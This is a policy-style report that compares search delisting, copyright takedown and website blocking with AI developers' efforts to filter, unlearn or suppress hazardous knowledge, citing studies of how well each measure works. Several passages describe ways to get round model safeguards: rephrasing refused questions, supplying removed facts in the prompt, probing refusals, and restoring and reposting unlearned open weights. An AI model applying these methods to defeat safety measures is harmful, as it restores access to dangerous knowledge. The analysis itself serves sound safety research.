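# Lessons from search delisting and takedown for removing dangerous knowledge from AI models

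## How information is delisted, taken down or removed from a model

Search engines, website hosts, internet providers and governments can all make online information harder to reach. A host can delete a file, a search engine can remove its link to the file, and an internet provider can block its customers from the site that carries it. People have used these measures against pirated films, outdated news about private individuals, images of child abuse and plans for printable guns.

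AI developers face a related problem. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous amounts of text. Some of it may contain hazardous knowledge, meaning information that would help someone cause serious harm, for example with a pathogen or a weapon. Developers can try to keep this knowledge out of a model, remove it later, or stop the model from repeating it to users.

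### Points of intervention online

A web page reaches its reader through a chain of separate parties. Barnes, Cooper and colleagues (2016) wrote *Technical Considerations for Internet Service Blocking and Filtering* for the Internet Architecture Board, a committee concerned with the internet's technical design. The paper divides the chain into endpoints (the reader's device and the server that holds the page), the networks between them, and "rendezvous services", which help one endpoint find the other. Rendezvous services include search engines and the domain name system (DNS), which turns a name such as example.com into a server's numerical address. US copyright law makes similar distinctions. Section 512 of *Title 17—Copyrights* (govinfo edition) has separate rules for companies that provide connections, keep temporary copies, host users' material, or provide search tools and links.

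Barnes and colleagues concluded that the best way to block a service is to disable it at the server. The usual legal tool is notice and takedown, in which a host or search engine removes material after receiving a complaint. Under Section 512, a copyright owner sends the host a written notice that identifies the work and gives enough detail to locate the offending material. The host keeps its protection from damages if it then acts "expeditiously to remove, or disable access to" that material. To be protected from a claim by the user who posted the material, the host must also tell that user about the removal. The user can reply with a counter-notice stating, under penalty of perjury, that the removal was a mistake. The host then restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant goes to court. The host doesn't have to search its own service for further copies to keep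 its protection, and a copy on another site generally needs its own notice.

A mirror is a copy of a site, file or model at another address. Some mirrors exist to defeat a takedown, but many are innocent. Barnes and colleagues give the example of the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores old versions of web pages. Under Section 512, the operator of a temporary copy must act on a notice only if the original site has already removed the material or disabled access to it, or a court has ordered the site to do so. Deletion therefore starts at the original site and reaches only the copies whose operators act on notices.

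**The search index.** Delisting removes a link from search results while the page stays online. The link disappears from results for a person's name, but other search words may still bring it up, according to *Search engine delisting* (2026), a factsheet from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators. The data also usually stays in the search engine's index and cache, according to *EDPB Publishes Guidelines on the Right to Be Forgotten*, a summary of the Board's guidelines by the law firm Hunton. Demotion is milder than delisting because it ranks a site lower without removing it. Google demotes sites that attract a high volume of valid copyright removals, and it acknowledges that only a website's owner can remove content entirely.

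Site blocking means ordering internet providers to stop their customers from reaching a website. The Internet Society's *Policy Brief* (2025) describes two common techniques. A DNS block returns a false answer when a customer's device looks up the site's address, while an IP block prevents any connection to the address itself. Customers can get round both with a virtual private network (VPN), which carries their traffic through a computer elsewhere, and can get round a DNS block simply by changing DNS provider. In *Mandated DNS Blocking* (2025), the Internet Society observes that blocked content also reappears under new domain names. The Society opposes such blocks partly because they are easy to evade. It also objects that they cut off lawful sites sharing an address or domain with the target, and that they undermine the basic design that keeps the internet open and globally reachable. Researchers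 have studied how many customers actually get round the block on The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site.

### The nearest equivalents in a model

A developer can first act on the training data. Data filtering means leaving chosen material out of that data so that the model never learns from it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that a training dataset behaves like a database, so a developer can find an item in it and delete it.

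Training then turns the data into weights, the numbers that hold what the model has learned. Unlearning is now often used broadly to mean changing a trained model so that it no longer has or shows particular knowledge. Most methods start from a forget set, the examples whose influence the developer wants to remove. One basic technique, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make those examples less probable instead of more probable. Because this tends to damage the model's other abilities, developers often train the model at the same time on a second set of material that it should retain. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, describes this technique and many variants.

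A developer who runs the model on its own servers can also use an input filter to reject certain requests or an output filter to check each answer before the user sees it.

Finally, many chatbots can read files that users supply or search the web, and either can provide information missing from the model's weights. Bogen and colleagues cite earlier work that named this effect "ununlearning". The user puts the missing facts into the prompt, and the model reasons with them as if they had never been removed.

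| Online | Usual measure | Nearest equivalent in a model | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source page or file | Takedown | Training data | Data filtering |
| Mirrors and caches | Further notices | Weights, including downloaded copies | Unlearning before release |
| Search index | Delisting, demotion | Outputs | Refusal training, output filters |
| Network connection | Site blocking | Documents and search tools in use | Input filters, limits on tools |

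Removing information from the web is only loosely comparable to removing it from a model. Taking down a page does not change a model that has already trained on it, and filtering the page out of a model's training data leaves it online. It also matters a great deal who holds the weights. Anyone can download, copy and change the weights of an open-weight model, so every download is in effect a mirror site. Bogen and colleagues note that such a model comes without filters. Whoever runs it has to add them, which someone who wants the hazardous answer will not do.

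### Removal and suppression

Bogen and colleagues argue that discussions of unlearning conflate two aims. Removal eliminates the influence of particular training data from a model's weights. Suppression keeps certain content out of the model's outputs, whatever the weights contain.

Removing information from a model is harder than deleting a record from a database, where each record has a known place and an operator can delete it without disturbing the others. Training transforms the examples into weights that nobody can read directly, and there is no clean way to find and remove what one document contributed. A developer can instead train a new model from scratch on data that lacks the document. Researchers call this the "gold standard", but it is often prohibitively expensive for today's largest models.

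Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the word "unlearning" for methods that aim at this result. Let *D* be the training data, *F* the forget set and *R* what is left of *D* without *F*. Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data give slightly different models, and the comparison has to be between probability distributions. Exact unlearning requires the altered model Θ′ to have the same distribution as Θ_R, a model trained afresh on *R*. The approximate version allows a small gap:

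Dist(𝓛(Θ′), 𝓛(Θ_R)) ≤ τ

Here 𝓛 stands for the distribution of a model, Dist for a chosen measure of distance and τ for the tolerance. Most work on hazardous knowledge does not meet this definition of unlearning, because a demand that a model forget how to make bombs does not specify a set of documents. Somebody has to decide whether the demand covers only step-by-step instructions or also the relevant chemistry, which Yoon and colleagues regard as a policy choice. The term is still commonly used for this work.

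Even perfect removal would not guarantee suppression, because models generalise. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on Creative Commons images. It can draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse without having trained on unlicensed pictures of him, apparently because the data included people's own photographs from places like Disney World. Similarly, a high-school chemistry curriculum contains enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules, and deleting all of it would make a model much less useful.

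Suppressing a model's output doesn't remove the information either. An output filter has to recognise forbidden content to stop it, so the system as a whole must retain some knowledge of that content. Bogen and colleagues compare output suppression with European delisting, where a search engine stops showing a link without necessarily deleting the data behind it.

Ren and colleagues suggest that data-protection law may require removal, while for harmful knowledge it may be enough to suppress the output. That seems right for a model that stays on its developer's servers, but it is much less convincing for open weights, where the user controls everything after the download.

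### Three measures of success

An intervention can succeed or fail in three respects, and a result on one of them is weak evidence about the others.

The simplest test of a removal is existence, meaning whether the information is still on a server or in a set of weights. Delisting fails this test by design. A second test is reach, the number of people who actually obtain the information, and delisting may do well on it even while every copy stays online. The EU's Digital Services Act, which Prighter reprints in *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3) — General Provisions*, covers both existence and reach. It defines content moderation by its effect on the "availability, visibility, and accessibility" of material, and includes demotion and removal among its examples. A third test is harm, meaning what people do with the information, and this is usually the reason for acting.

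Bogen and colleagues draw parallel distinctions for models, separating a model from its outputs and those outputs from the uses people make of them. They imagine a user who already has a recipe for a toxic molecule from another source and needs help with one step. The model supplies a single detail that is innocuous in itself but lets the user finish, and a filter looking for dangerous recipes would not catch it. Common tests do not cover this case. WMDP, a typical one, consists of multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber risks. A lower score after unlearning shows that the model answers those questions less well, but other evidence is needed to show whether the knowledge has left the weights or whether anyone is safer.

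### The cheapest remaining route

Reach depends on what people do when one route to the information closes. In a simple model, each seeker places some value on the information and can get it by several routes. Each route has some friction, meaning the time, money, skill or risk it requires. The seeker takes the easiest remaining route, and gives up if its friction exceeds what the information is worth to them. Closing a route therefore reduces access only if the easiest route left has more friction than the easiest one before. It stops people who value the information enough to accept the old friction but not the new.

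Suppose 1,000 people want a certain file (these numbers are invented). It is worth $5 to 700 of them, $30 to another 250, and $500 to the last 50. Getting it from any of three mirrors takes $1 worth of time and trouble. Getting it from a private forum costs $20, and a patient reader could piece the contents together from specialist literature for $200.

| Routes closed (invented figures) | Cheapest cost left | People who get the file | Share who value it at $500 |
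|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 | 1,000 | 5% |
| One mirror | $1 | 1,000 | 5% |
| All three mirrors | $20 | 300 | 17% |
| Mirrors and forum | $200 | 50 | 100% |

Closing one or two mirrors of a file does not reduce access, because users move to a remaining copy (displacement). Closing a third cuts access by 70%. The users who remain are those who wanted the file most, and each further closure narrows the group to the most determined among them.

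The reduction in harm depends on which people would misuse the file. Suppose 12 of the 1,000 would, eight of them among the 50 most determined and two in each of the other groups. Closing the mirrors and the forum then cuts the number of people who get the file by 95%, but misuse by only a third. If eight of the 12 are instead in the casual majority, closing the mirrors alone cuts misuse by two thirds. Determination and bad intent may well go together, but each case needs its own evidence.

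In this model, delisting can sometimes do more than a takedown. If nearly everyone finds the three mirrors through one search engine, dropping all three links might raise the cost of reaching each mirror from $1 to $8. The 700 casual seekers would then give up, even though every file was still online. Anyone who had saved an address would still pay $1, and anyone willing to try a different search engine would pay little more.

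Blocks can become easier to bypass over time. Barnes and colleagues describe network operators who accept an imperfect block because they expect few users to bother with the special software needed to get around it. They warn that the longer such a block stays in place, the more likely it is that easy tools for bypassing it will appear. Trying to suppress information can also draw attention to it and lead more people to look for it.

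People can also get hazardous knowledge from other companies' models, open-weight models, search engines and textbooks, so removing it from one of several equally capable models may be like taking down one mirror of a website while the others stay up. If a developer has removed knowledge from an open-weight model, restoring it takes computing, money and data, but only one person has to do it. If that person posts the restored weights, everyone else only has to find, download and run them.

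## Delisting under Europe's right to be forgotten

Since 2014, people in Europe have been able to ask search engines to remove certain pages from the results for their name. The pages stay online, so delisting helps only if fewer people find them. There is good data on who makes these requests and how Google decides them, but very little on whether fewer people see the information afterwards.

### The Google Spain ruling

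The right began with Mario Costeja González, a Spanish lawyer. Google's results for his name included a notice in the newspaper *La Vanguardia* about an auction of his property to recover social security debts, according to 5RB's *Google Spain SL v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos*, a case summary by a barristers' chambers. The notice dated from 1998, and he had since paid the debt in full. He complained to Spain's data-protection agency about both the newspaper and Google. The agency rejected the complaint against the newspaper because it considered the publication legally justified, but it ordered Google to remove the data, according to JD Supra's *Court defines its territorial reach*. Google appealed, and the Spanish court referred questions of EU law to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

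In *Google Spain SL v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (2014), the CJEU held that a search engine is responsible for its own handling of personal data, even on pages that others published. According to the CJEU's press release, *Judgment in Case C-131/12* (2014), a person can take a delisting request directly to the search engine and, if it refuses, to the authorities. Costeja therefore had a remedy against Google even though the newspaper could lawfully keep the notice online.

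The search engine must remove links that are "inadequate, irrelevant or no longer relevant, or excessive", but must also weigh the public interest. Under the ruling, the person's rights normally outweigh the search engine's economic interest and the public's interest in finding the page through that person's name, according to a summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory. The public's interest can outweigh those rights if, for example, the person plays a role in public life. The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, gives privacy and freedom of expression equal weight, as Kulk and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) explain in *Privacy, freedom of expression, and the right to be forgotten in Europe*. It protects the right to receive information as well as to publish it, so removing a link can restrict free expression even when the article stays up.

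### From request to decision

In *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten*, Bertram, Bursztein and colleagues at Google (2019) describe how the company handles a delisting request. The requester fills in an online form, proves their identity with a document, and lists the exact URLs and the searches that lead to them. At least one reviewer then examines the request by hand. After checking that the request is valid and that the requester has a connection to an eligible country, the reviewer considers who the requester is, what the page contains and who published it. For example, a politician has a weaker claim than a child, and a government may have published a record because it wanted the public to know about it.

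Google delisted an interview with a minor who had survived a terrorist attack. It refused to delist an article about a senior company figure's long prison sentence for attempted fraud, because the crime was serious and relevant to the person's profession. Google also delisted 150 URLs for a businessman who had sent a document as proof of his acquittal, then restored them when reviewers discovered it was forged. The median decision took 85 days in the first two months, but six days from January 2017.

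In October 2026 a court in Milan ruled that this procedure was inadequate. It upheld a collective action by members of Algopolio, a digital rights association, and gave Google until 15 November to change the process, according to Sky TG24's *Diritto all'oblio, Tribunale Milano accoglie azione contro Google* (2026). The court objected to overly standardised, automated responses, according to Telecompaper's *Milan court orders Google to overhaul 'right to be forgotten' process*. Google must let requesters submit supporting documents and give them understandable reasons for a refusal, according to Adnkronos' *Diritto all'oblio, il Tribunale di Milano ordina a Google di modificare le* (2026). Google said that it would appeal and that dedicated staff examine each case. Bertram and colleagues also wrote that Google's decisions involve no automation. The court and Google could both be partly right,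 since staff may decide each case but send the decision as a form letter.

*The Right to be Forgotten in the Media* (Xue, Magno and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of John Doe, who asks Google to delist an article about his trip to Shanghai. If Google granted the request, the article would disappear from results for "john doe" but not for "trip to shanghai".

A publisher can go further by adding the page to a file that tells search engines' crawlers to ignore it, which removes it from results for every search. Bertram and colleagues found that one popular Italian news site had done this for roughly 20% of the URLs that people had asked Google to delist. Google had refused, on public interest grounds, to delist some of the pages the site blocked. However, many directory sites have their own search boxes, which still find a person's entry after Google has delisted it.

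### Territorial limits

Google at first delisted pages only on its European sites, such as google.fr, so someone in Paris could still find the link on google.com. In 2015 France's data-protection regulator, CNIL, ordered Google to delist worldwide. Google refused, but in 2016 it extended delisting to google.com for searches made from Europe. It now removes a link from all its European results and uses location signals to restrict access from the requester's country, according to Google's *Requests to delist content under European privacy law*. A person searching from New York can still see the link, and so can a European who uses a VPN.

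The dispute with CNIL reached the CJEU, which ruled in September 2019 that EU law requires delisting across the member states but not worldwide.

### Who makes requests, and what Google grants

Bertram and colleagues analysed all European delisting requests to Google from May 2014 to May 2019. In those five years, 502,648 requesters asked Google to delist 3,231,694 URLs, and it delisted 44.5% of them. Requesters from France, Germany and the United Kingdom accounted for half of the total.

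Three quarters of requesters asked for five URLs or fewer, but a few used the system heavily. The top 1,000, 0.2% of the total, submitted 16.3% of the URLs and obtained 23.4% of the delistings. Many of them were law firms and reputation-management companies, and the busiest asked Google to delist 8,222 URLs. By these figures, Google granted about 64% of this group's URLs and about 41% of everyone else's. Professionals may choose stronger cases or make fewer mistakes on the form.

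Success also depended strongly on what the page contained. These are some of the main categories from January 2016 to May 2019, leaving out requests with errors such as an incomplete address:

| Content of the page | Share of URLs requested | Share of these delisted |
|---|---|---|
| Personal information, such as a home address | 7.7% | 96.8% |
| Sensitive information, such as health or sexual orientation | 2.5% | 92.6% |
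| Crime | 8.6% | 48.2% |
| Material the requester wrote | 9.2% | 34.4% |
| Professional information | 23.9% | 20.7% |
| Professional wrongdoing | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Politics | 3.5% | 3.4% |

Requesters' errors caused 25.8% of refusals in this later period, or the refusal of 25.8% of all requests; the study's wording allows either reading. The overall rate of 44.5% is therefore a poor guide to how often privacy prevails on the merits. Outsiders also cannot check individual decisions, because Google keeps the requesters and exact URLs confidential.

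By mid-February 2025 Google had received 1,728,375 requests covering 6,809,234 URLs. It had delisted 51.3% of the URLs it had ruled on, which implies that it delisted nearly 60% of those it ruled on after the five-year study ended. In the year to February 2025, people asked Google to delist about 68,000 URLs a month, up from about 47,000 a month between 2015 and 2019. In Poland, requests rose from roughly 13,800 in 2024 to nearly 24,200 in 2025, according to Polskie Radio's *Surge in Polish requests to remove search results* (2026).

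### Working out what Google has delisted

When Google delists a page, it tells the site's operator which URL is affected but not who requested the delisting. Several British news organisations published these URLs for the sake of transparency. Xue and colleagues collected 283 of them from the BBC, the *Telegraph*, the *Daily Mail* and the *Guardian*. Many of the articles were about sexual assault, murder, financial misconduct or other crimes.

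The researchers then tried to identify the requesters. An article contained about two names on average, so there were few candidates. Because Google hides a delisted page only from searches on the requester's name, they could search for each name and see which one made the article disappear. They identified 80 people this way, who accounted for 103 of the 283 articles. Most of the other articles probably did not contain the requester's name.

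The same gap can expose delistings that nobody has published. Xue and colleagues tested this on 85,123 articles from the Spanish newspaper *El Mundo*. They narrowed these to 4,164 likely candidates and found two that Google had apparently delisted, along with the requesters' names. They conjectured that someone with more resources could uncover 30% to 40% of delisted media links across the EU.

That estimate deserves caution because it rests largely on the British sample, where the method identified a requester for 36% of articles already known to be delisted. Finding unknown delistings requires checking a very large number of articles, and Google limits automated searches. Xue and colleagues also expected the method to work much less well on social networks, where a few delisted pages are among billions of others. News sites accounted for only about 75,000 of the 1.5 million URLs submitted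 for delisting by then. Still, the news articles include many of the most sensitive cases, and the two successes show that the weakness is real.

The problem is also hard to fix. Google could hide the article from every search, but many people would consider that censorship, and anyone who knew the article existed could still notice it was missing. Xue and colleagues recommended that Google stop notifying publishers. They also warned that delisted pages might become easier to find if Google explained its decisions in more detail, so requesters' privacy is in tension with public scrutiny of the process.

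They used google.com, which still showed the links, to see how prominent the pages would have been without delisting. A search for the requester's name brought up the article in the first ten results for 37 of the 80 people. For 26 others, it was not in the first 200. Rankings on the British site may have differed, but delisting probably had little effect on casual searchers in those 26 cases, since hardly anyone reads that far.

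### Attention after delisting

Costeja's case is a famous example of the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress information draws more attention to it. He won the right to have an old debt forgotten, but his name now appears on thousands of websites.

Xue and colleagues checked for a Streisand effect among the people they had identified. They compared searches and tweets about each person in the two months before and after a news organisation republished the delisted link. Google's search data covered only 22 of the 80 people, and searches rose for 10 and fell for 12. Twitter data covered 44 people, and tweets rose for 20 and fell for 24. The Streisand effect was therefore not general, although some of the increases on Twitter were large. Two people went from almost no attention to a clear peak after republication, which could be a real effect or random noise.

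This test is narrow because it measures only the effect of news organisations republishing a link without the requester's name alongside it. The missing search data also shows that most of these people attracted too few searches for Google to report a trend.

None of these figures measure how many people stopped seeing the information. Bertram and colleagues counted requests and decisions, while Xue and colleagues studied whether outsiders could detect a delisting and whether it attracted attention. Neither team tracked visits to the pages before and after delisting, or asked whether requesters found it easier to get a job or a flat. A useful study would compare visits to delisted pages with visits to similar pages that Google had refused to delist. Xue and colleagues concluded that the right had been "largely working", but presented this as their opinion.

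### Withholding an answer while keeping the knowledge

Bogen and colleagues compare delisting to output suppression, and people can get around both in similar ways. Someone who rephrases a question that a chatbot has refused may still get the answer, just as a search for the trip to Shanghai still finds the article about John Doe.

Refusals can also reveal what has been restricted. A user could ask two models the same questions, or ask one model about neighbouring topics, and see which questions go unanswered. Discovering a delisting in this way harms someone with an old conviction because it connects their name to the page again. Discovering a restriction matters less for hazardous knowledge, because people already expect developers to restrict help with pathogens and weapons. Knowing that a model is withholding an answer also doesn't supply the answer, whereas anyone who works out the title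 of a delisted article can easily find it.

The people searching are different too. An employer who looks up a job applicant may not know about an old conviction and so have no reason to try other search terms. Hiding the link from searches on the applicant's name could therefore work very well. Someone who asks a model how to make a toxin already knows what they are looking for and can keep rephrasing the question. Even if delisting hid convictions from most employers, that would be poor evidence that refusals stop a determined person from getting hazardous knowledge.

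## Copyright takedown, search demotion and website blocking

The evidence on copyright is much better than the evidence on privacy delisting, where nobody has measured how many people stop seeing a page after Google delists it. Publishers, film studios, search engines and internet providers have removed, demoted or blocked huge amounts of pirated material, and researchers have tracked what people did next.

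### The takedown procedure and its volume

The US Congress created notice and takedown in 1998, in Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Copyright owners wanted online services to be liable for whatever their users posted, as publishers are for what they print. The services objected that they could not check millions of posts in advance. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) describes the law as a compromise in which services escape liability if they act on complaints.

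The copyright owner sends a notice, the service removes the material or the link to it, and the user who posted it can reply with a counter-notice. A service that follows this procedure has a "safe harbour", which protects it from damages for its users' infringement. Those damages can be large enough to bankrupt a company, so a service has good reason to comply even with a doubtful notice.

Around 2010, Google processed 250,000 takedown requests in a year. In 2025 it processed more than five billion, according to *A DMCA “Bot War”*, an article from the file-sharing news site TorrentFreak. Each request covers one web address. One company, Link-Busters, sent 3.2 billion of them on behalf of book publishers, mostly against "shadow libraries" that offer pirated books. Software finds the links and sends the requests, and Google probably uses software to handle most of them.

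Google removed about 54% of the reported addresses from its results. Another 35% were not in its index, often because they belonged to new mirrors that Google had not yet visited. Google blacklisted these addresses so that they would not appear later. About 8% repeated earlier reports, and Google took no action on 3%.

Enforcement causes some of this growth, according to TorrentFreak's *Google's Piracy Purge*. When a site moves to a new domain to escape a block, all its pages get new addresses, and copyright owners have to report them again. The number of removals is therefore a poor measure of how hard pirated material is to find.

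### Mistaken and abusive notices

Urban and colleagues drew a random sample from 108 million requests that Lumen, a public archive of takedown notices, received over six months. Most concerned Google's web search, and all the sampled requests appeared to come from automated systems. Reviewers who checked the sample by hand judged nearly 30% of the requests questionable. In about 4%, the targeted page did not match the work in the complaint, which implies about 4.5 million such errors in the full set. Another 15% may not have identified the work or the infringing material clearly enough. About 7% raised a question of fair use, the US rule that permits some copying for purposes such as criticism. Some requests targeted sites that had already shut down.

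A questionable request is not necessarily wrong, since a vague notice may still point to a pirated film. A post on a University of Akron blog said the study was narrow and overstated its findings. The sample is certainly narrow, because Google's web search receives far more automated notices than most services. Urban and colleagues also interviewed service providers, most of which received fairly few notices and still had staff review them. Google partly funded the research with a gift and benefits from evidence of careless complaints, although the researchers say no funder reviewed the work before its release. The 4% rate of outright mismatches is probably the most reliable figure because it requires the least legal judgement.

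People also send flawed notices. In a separate sample of Google image search notices, mostly from individuals and small businesses, 70% raised serious questions about their validity. One person sent 53% of the notices in the sample, all of them probably invalid, and the rate among the remaining notices was a little over a third. Karaganis told TorrentFreak (*28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are "Questionable"*) that human senders were worse than software on average, and that automation's problem was producing too many notices for anyone to review properly.

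Some complainants abuse the system deliberately. A British driving school asked Google to remove a competitor's homepage for copying its alphabetical list of places, according to Google's *What is a copyright removal request?*. Search Engine Journal has described people who posed as copyright owners to push competitors down the rankings. According to Google's report *How Google Fights Piracy* (2018), an employee of a Turkish media network used copyright notices to take down dissidents' videos criticising the government of Azerbaijan, and YouTube later restored the videos.

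Counter-notices are supposed to correct such mistakes, but few people send them. Urban and colleagues found none in their samples, and services told them the process was impractical. In 2017 YouTube received takedown requests for more than 7 million videos and counter-notices for just over 200,000, or about 3%. It rejected more than two thirds of the counter-notices after a first review. Anyone who sends one also risks a lawsuit, so a user's silence is weak evidence that a removal was correct. AI developers who filter training data automatically will also discard harmless documents by mistake, and the people who wrote them won't receive a notice they could dispute.

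### How long pirated copies last

Even an accurate notice usually removes only one copy. In *Clickonomics*, Lauinger, Szydlowski and colleagues measured how long pirated files lasted on services such as Megaupload and Rapidshare, where anyone could upload a large file and share a link to it. In 2011 and 2012, they repeatedly checked whether 1.4 million links from two popular blogs listing newly released films, shows, music and software still worked. On most hosts, more than half the links lasted at least 30 days. Most early deletions came within three to five days, which suggests that copyright owners acted quickly but missed many copies.

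Each title also had many copies. In March 2012, the median title on one of the blogs had 43 alternative links. If copyright owners had a 90% chance of removing each copy, independently of the others, the chance of removing all 43 would be 0.9⁴³, or about 1%, so about 99% of such titles would still be available somewhere. In reality, an owner who searches for one film may find many copies at once, but would still have to find nearly all of them.

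When a host became stricter, uploaders moved elsewhere. Uploads to Rapidshare fell sharply in 2010 when it stopped rewarding people for popular files, and uploads to Hotfile fell in 2011 when it began deleting the accounts of repeat infringers. Blogs linked to other hosts instead. By April 2012, one blog linked to almost 300 hosts, and anyone with moderate programming skills could start a new one using a $200 script. After the authorities seized Megaupload's assets in January 2012, several other hosts closed or stopped paying uploaders, but new ones kept appearing.

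These results show whether copies exist, but not how many people gave up looking for them. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of books whose pirated copies a private company had removed from websites and search results. Sales of those books rose by about 15%, so some people evidently did give up looking. Takedown can apparently reduce reach even when many copies survive.

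### Why speed and coverage matter

Sellers of counterfeit goods need search engines to bring them customers. Wang, Der and colleagues followed these sellers for eight months from November 2013 in *Search + Seizure*. Many sellers hacked ordinary websites and filled them with phrases such as "cheap louis vuitton" so that the sites would rank highly on Google. Shoppers who clicked on these results ended up in a counterfeit store. The researchers ran daily searches covering 16 brands and product types, and found 7,484 stores. They estimated sales by starting test orders at intervals and comparing the order numbers. If a store issued number 1,000 one week and number 1,050 the next, it had taken at most about 50 orders in between.

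Google put a hacking warning on only 2.5% of the fraudulent results, and the warnings took an average of 13 to 32 days to appear. Luxury brands went to court to seize the stores' domain names, but they reached only 3.9% of the stores, after roughly seven to ten weeks. The sellers then redirected shoppers from 187 of the 290 seized stores to new ones, on average within one or two weeks and in one case within 24 hours. A new domain cost the seller a few dollars, while seizing it in court could cost 50 to 100 times as much.

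Broader action may work better. In December 2013, most results for one large group of stores dropped out of Google's top 100, and half of those left carried warnings. Orders fell, and the stores stopped processing them. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether Google had demoted the sites or the sellers had stopped promoting them. Another group had hardly any results in the top 10 during March 2014 but hundreds in the top 100, and its orders held steady. A search engine may therefore have to push such sites well beyond the first page to reduce sales. Google helped fund the study, though the findings on its warnings were unflattering.

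### Google's demotion of pirate sites

Google has demoted heavily reported pirate sites since 2012. The more of a domain's addresses it removes after copyright complaints, the less likely the whole domain is to rank highly, according to the American Bar Association's *Beyond DMCA*. Demotion therefore also affects pages that nobody has reported.

In a filing to the US Copyright Office in February 2022, Google stated that demotion cuts a site's traffic from Google Search by 89% on average. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Strengthens The Pirate (DMCA) Penalty Algorithm* (2022) quotes the passage. The figure was already several years old, since Google's 2018 report had included it and dated it to May 2016. Google also had an interest in reporting a high number. The Copyright Office was examining technical measures against piracy, and Google argued that no new legislation was necessary, according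 to TorrentFreak's *Google Punishes Prerelease Piracy Sites Harder in Search Results* (2022). Some support comes from a major torrent site, which helps people download files from each other. It acknowledged in 2014 that its search traffic had halved within a week of a change to the demotion system.

The 89% drop covers only visits from Google Search. If a site got 40% of its visitors from Google (an invented figure), losing 89% of them would reduce its total traffic by about 36%, or by less if some of them had saved the site's address and went there directly.

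Some sites tried to escape demotion by redirecting visitors to a new domain. Google says it has made this much harder, but its 2018 report gives no figures. Demotion also lets smaller pirate sites with fewer complaints against them move up toward the top of the results. An average for demoted sites would not include those gains. Wang and colleagues found that when one counterfeiting group disappeared, rival groups similarly took its place.

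Google had demoted more than 65,000 sites by 2018. Copyright owners reported about 882 million addresses in 2017, 9% fewer than in 2016, and Google suggested that the demotions might have contributed to the fall. The number had grown more than fivefold by 2025, so any relief was temporary.

### An experiment with search rankings

A searcher who doesn't see a pirate site might buy the film or look for another pirate site. *Do Search Engines Influence Media Piracy?* (Sivan, Smith and Telang, 2014) reports a randomised experiment at Carnegie Mellon University that tested which they do. Participants chose a film they wanted to watch from a list of 50 and received a $20 prepaid card, which they could spend on anything. The researchers asked them to find the film using a custom search engine and told them the purpose was to test how well the engine worked.

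The engine took 100 results from a major search engine and showed them unchanged to some participants. For a second group, it put legal sources in the first three places on every page and removed all pirate links from the first page. For a third group, it did the reverse. A second experiment, with college-aged participants, added milder versions that changed only the top three results on the first page. All participants then reported where they had got the film.

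| Search results | General sample: share who got a legal copy | College-aged sample: share who got a legal copy |
|---|---|---|
| Legal links strongly promoted | 94% | 92% |
| Legal links mildly promoted | Not tested | 76% |
| Unchanged | 80% | 62% |
| Pirate links mildly promoted | Not tested | 48% |
| Pirate links strongly promoted | 57% | 39% |

Even people who seemed to want a free copy often got a legal one when the engine strongly promoted legal links. In the general sample, 15 of 17 such people did, compared with 4 of 12 who saw unchanged results. Among the college-aged participants, 10 of 14 did, compared with none of 13. However, the researchers inferred what people wanted from search terms such as "download" or "stream", which a willing buyer might also use. The groups were also tiny. In both samples, people who used these terms were more likely to buy when the engine strongly promoted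 pirate links than when it changed nothing, a difference that is probably due to chance.

The main result is more reliable because the researchers assigned people at random, and similar shares dropped out of each group. The effect may differ in size in everyday life. Legal copies cost about $10 on average, and participants had just received $20, so buying was easier than usual. The analysis of the first experiment included only 196 of the 632 people who saw the task. The university's research centre also received gifts from the Motion Picture Association of America, the film studios' trade body, which had funded research arguing that search engines did too little about piracy. Sivan and colleagues state that the association had no control over their work.

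### Blocking one site, 19 sites and 53 sites

Smith and Telang also worked with Danaher and Hersh on the study of British website blocking. UK courts ordered six internet providers, which together had 98% of the market, to block piracy sites, though the pirated files all stayed online. The providers blocked The Pirate Bay, then the country's most popular piracy site, in May 2012, 19 more sites in November 2013 and another 53 in November 2014.

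The blocks applied to almost everyone in the country, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Danaher and colleagues instead compared people by how often they had used the blocked sites before. People who had never visited the sites lost nothing, so any change in their viewing reflected general trends, such as the growth of Netflix. If heavy users changed more than light users did, the block was the likely cause. For 2014, the researchers had data on 24,620 people who had agreed to let a market research company track their browsing. For the earlier blocks, the company supplied only monthly figures for ten groups of users.

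In simplified form, the model for 2014 was:

ln(expected visits) = aᵢ + b·After + c·(After × Useᵢ)

Here aᵢ is person *i*'s usual level of visits to a type of site, and After changes from 0 to 1 when the block takes effect. Useᵢ is the person's average monthly visits to the blocked sites before the block. The general trend is *b*, and *c* is the extra change for each of those monthly visits. For legal streaming sites, *c* was 0.0104, so someone who had visited the blocked sites ten times a month made about 11% more visits to legal sites than they would have without the block.

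The first row of this table shows the total fall in visits to the blocked sites. The other rows show the change per monthly visit made to those sites before they were blocked.

| Type of site | 2012: one site | 2013: 19 sites | 2014: 53 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked sites | Down 80–95% | Down 80–90% | Down 88% |
| Other pirate sites | Torrent sites up 0.2%, file hosts unclear | File hosts down 1.4%, no fall for torrent sites | Down 1.2% |
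| VPN sites | Up 1.1% | Up 4.5% | Unclear |
| Legal subscription sites | No lasting change | Up 1.3% | Up 1.0% |

Among all people who had used the blocked sites, legal viewing rose by about 8% after the 2013 block and by 7% to 12% after the 2014 block. The 2014 increase was small in absolute terms, at roughly one extra viewing session per person every four to six months. Among those who did not already have a legal subscription, the block also raised the chance of starting one by an estimated 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points.

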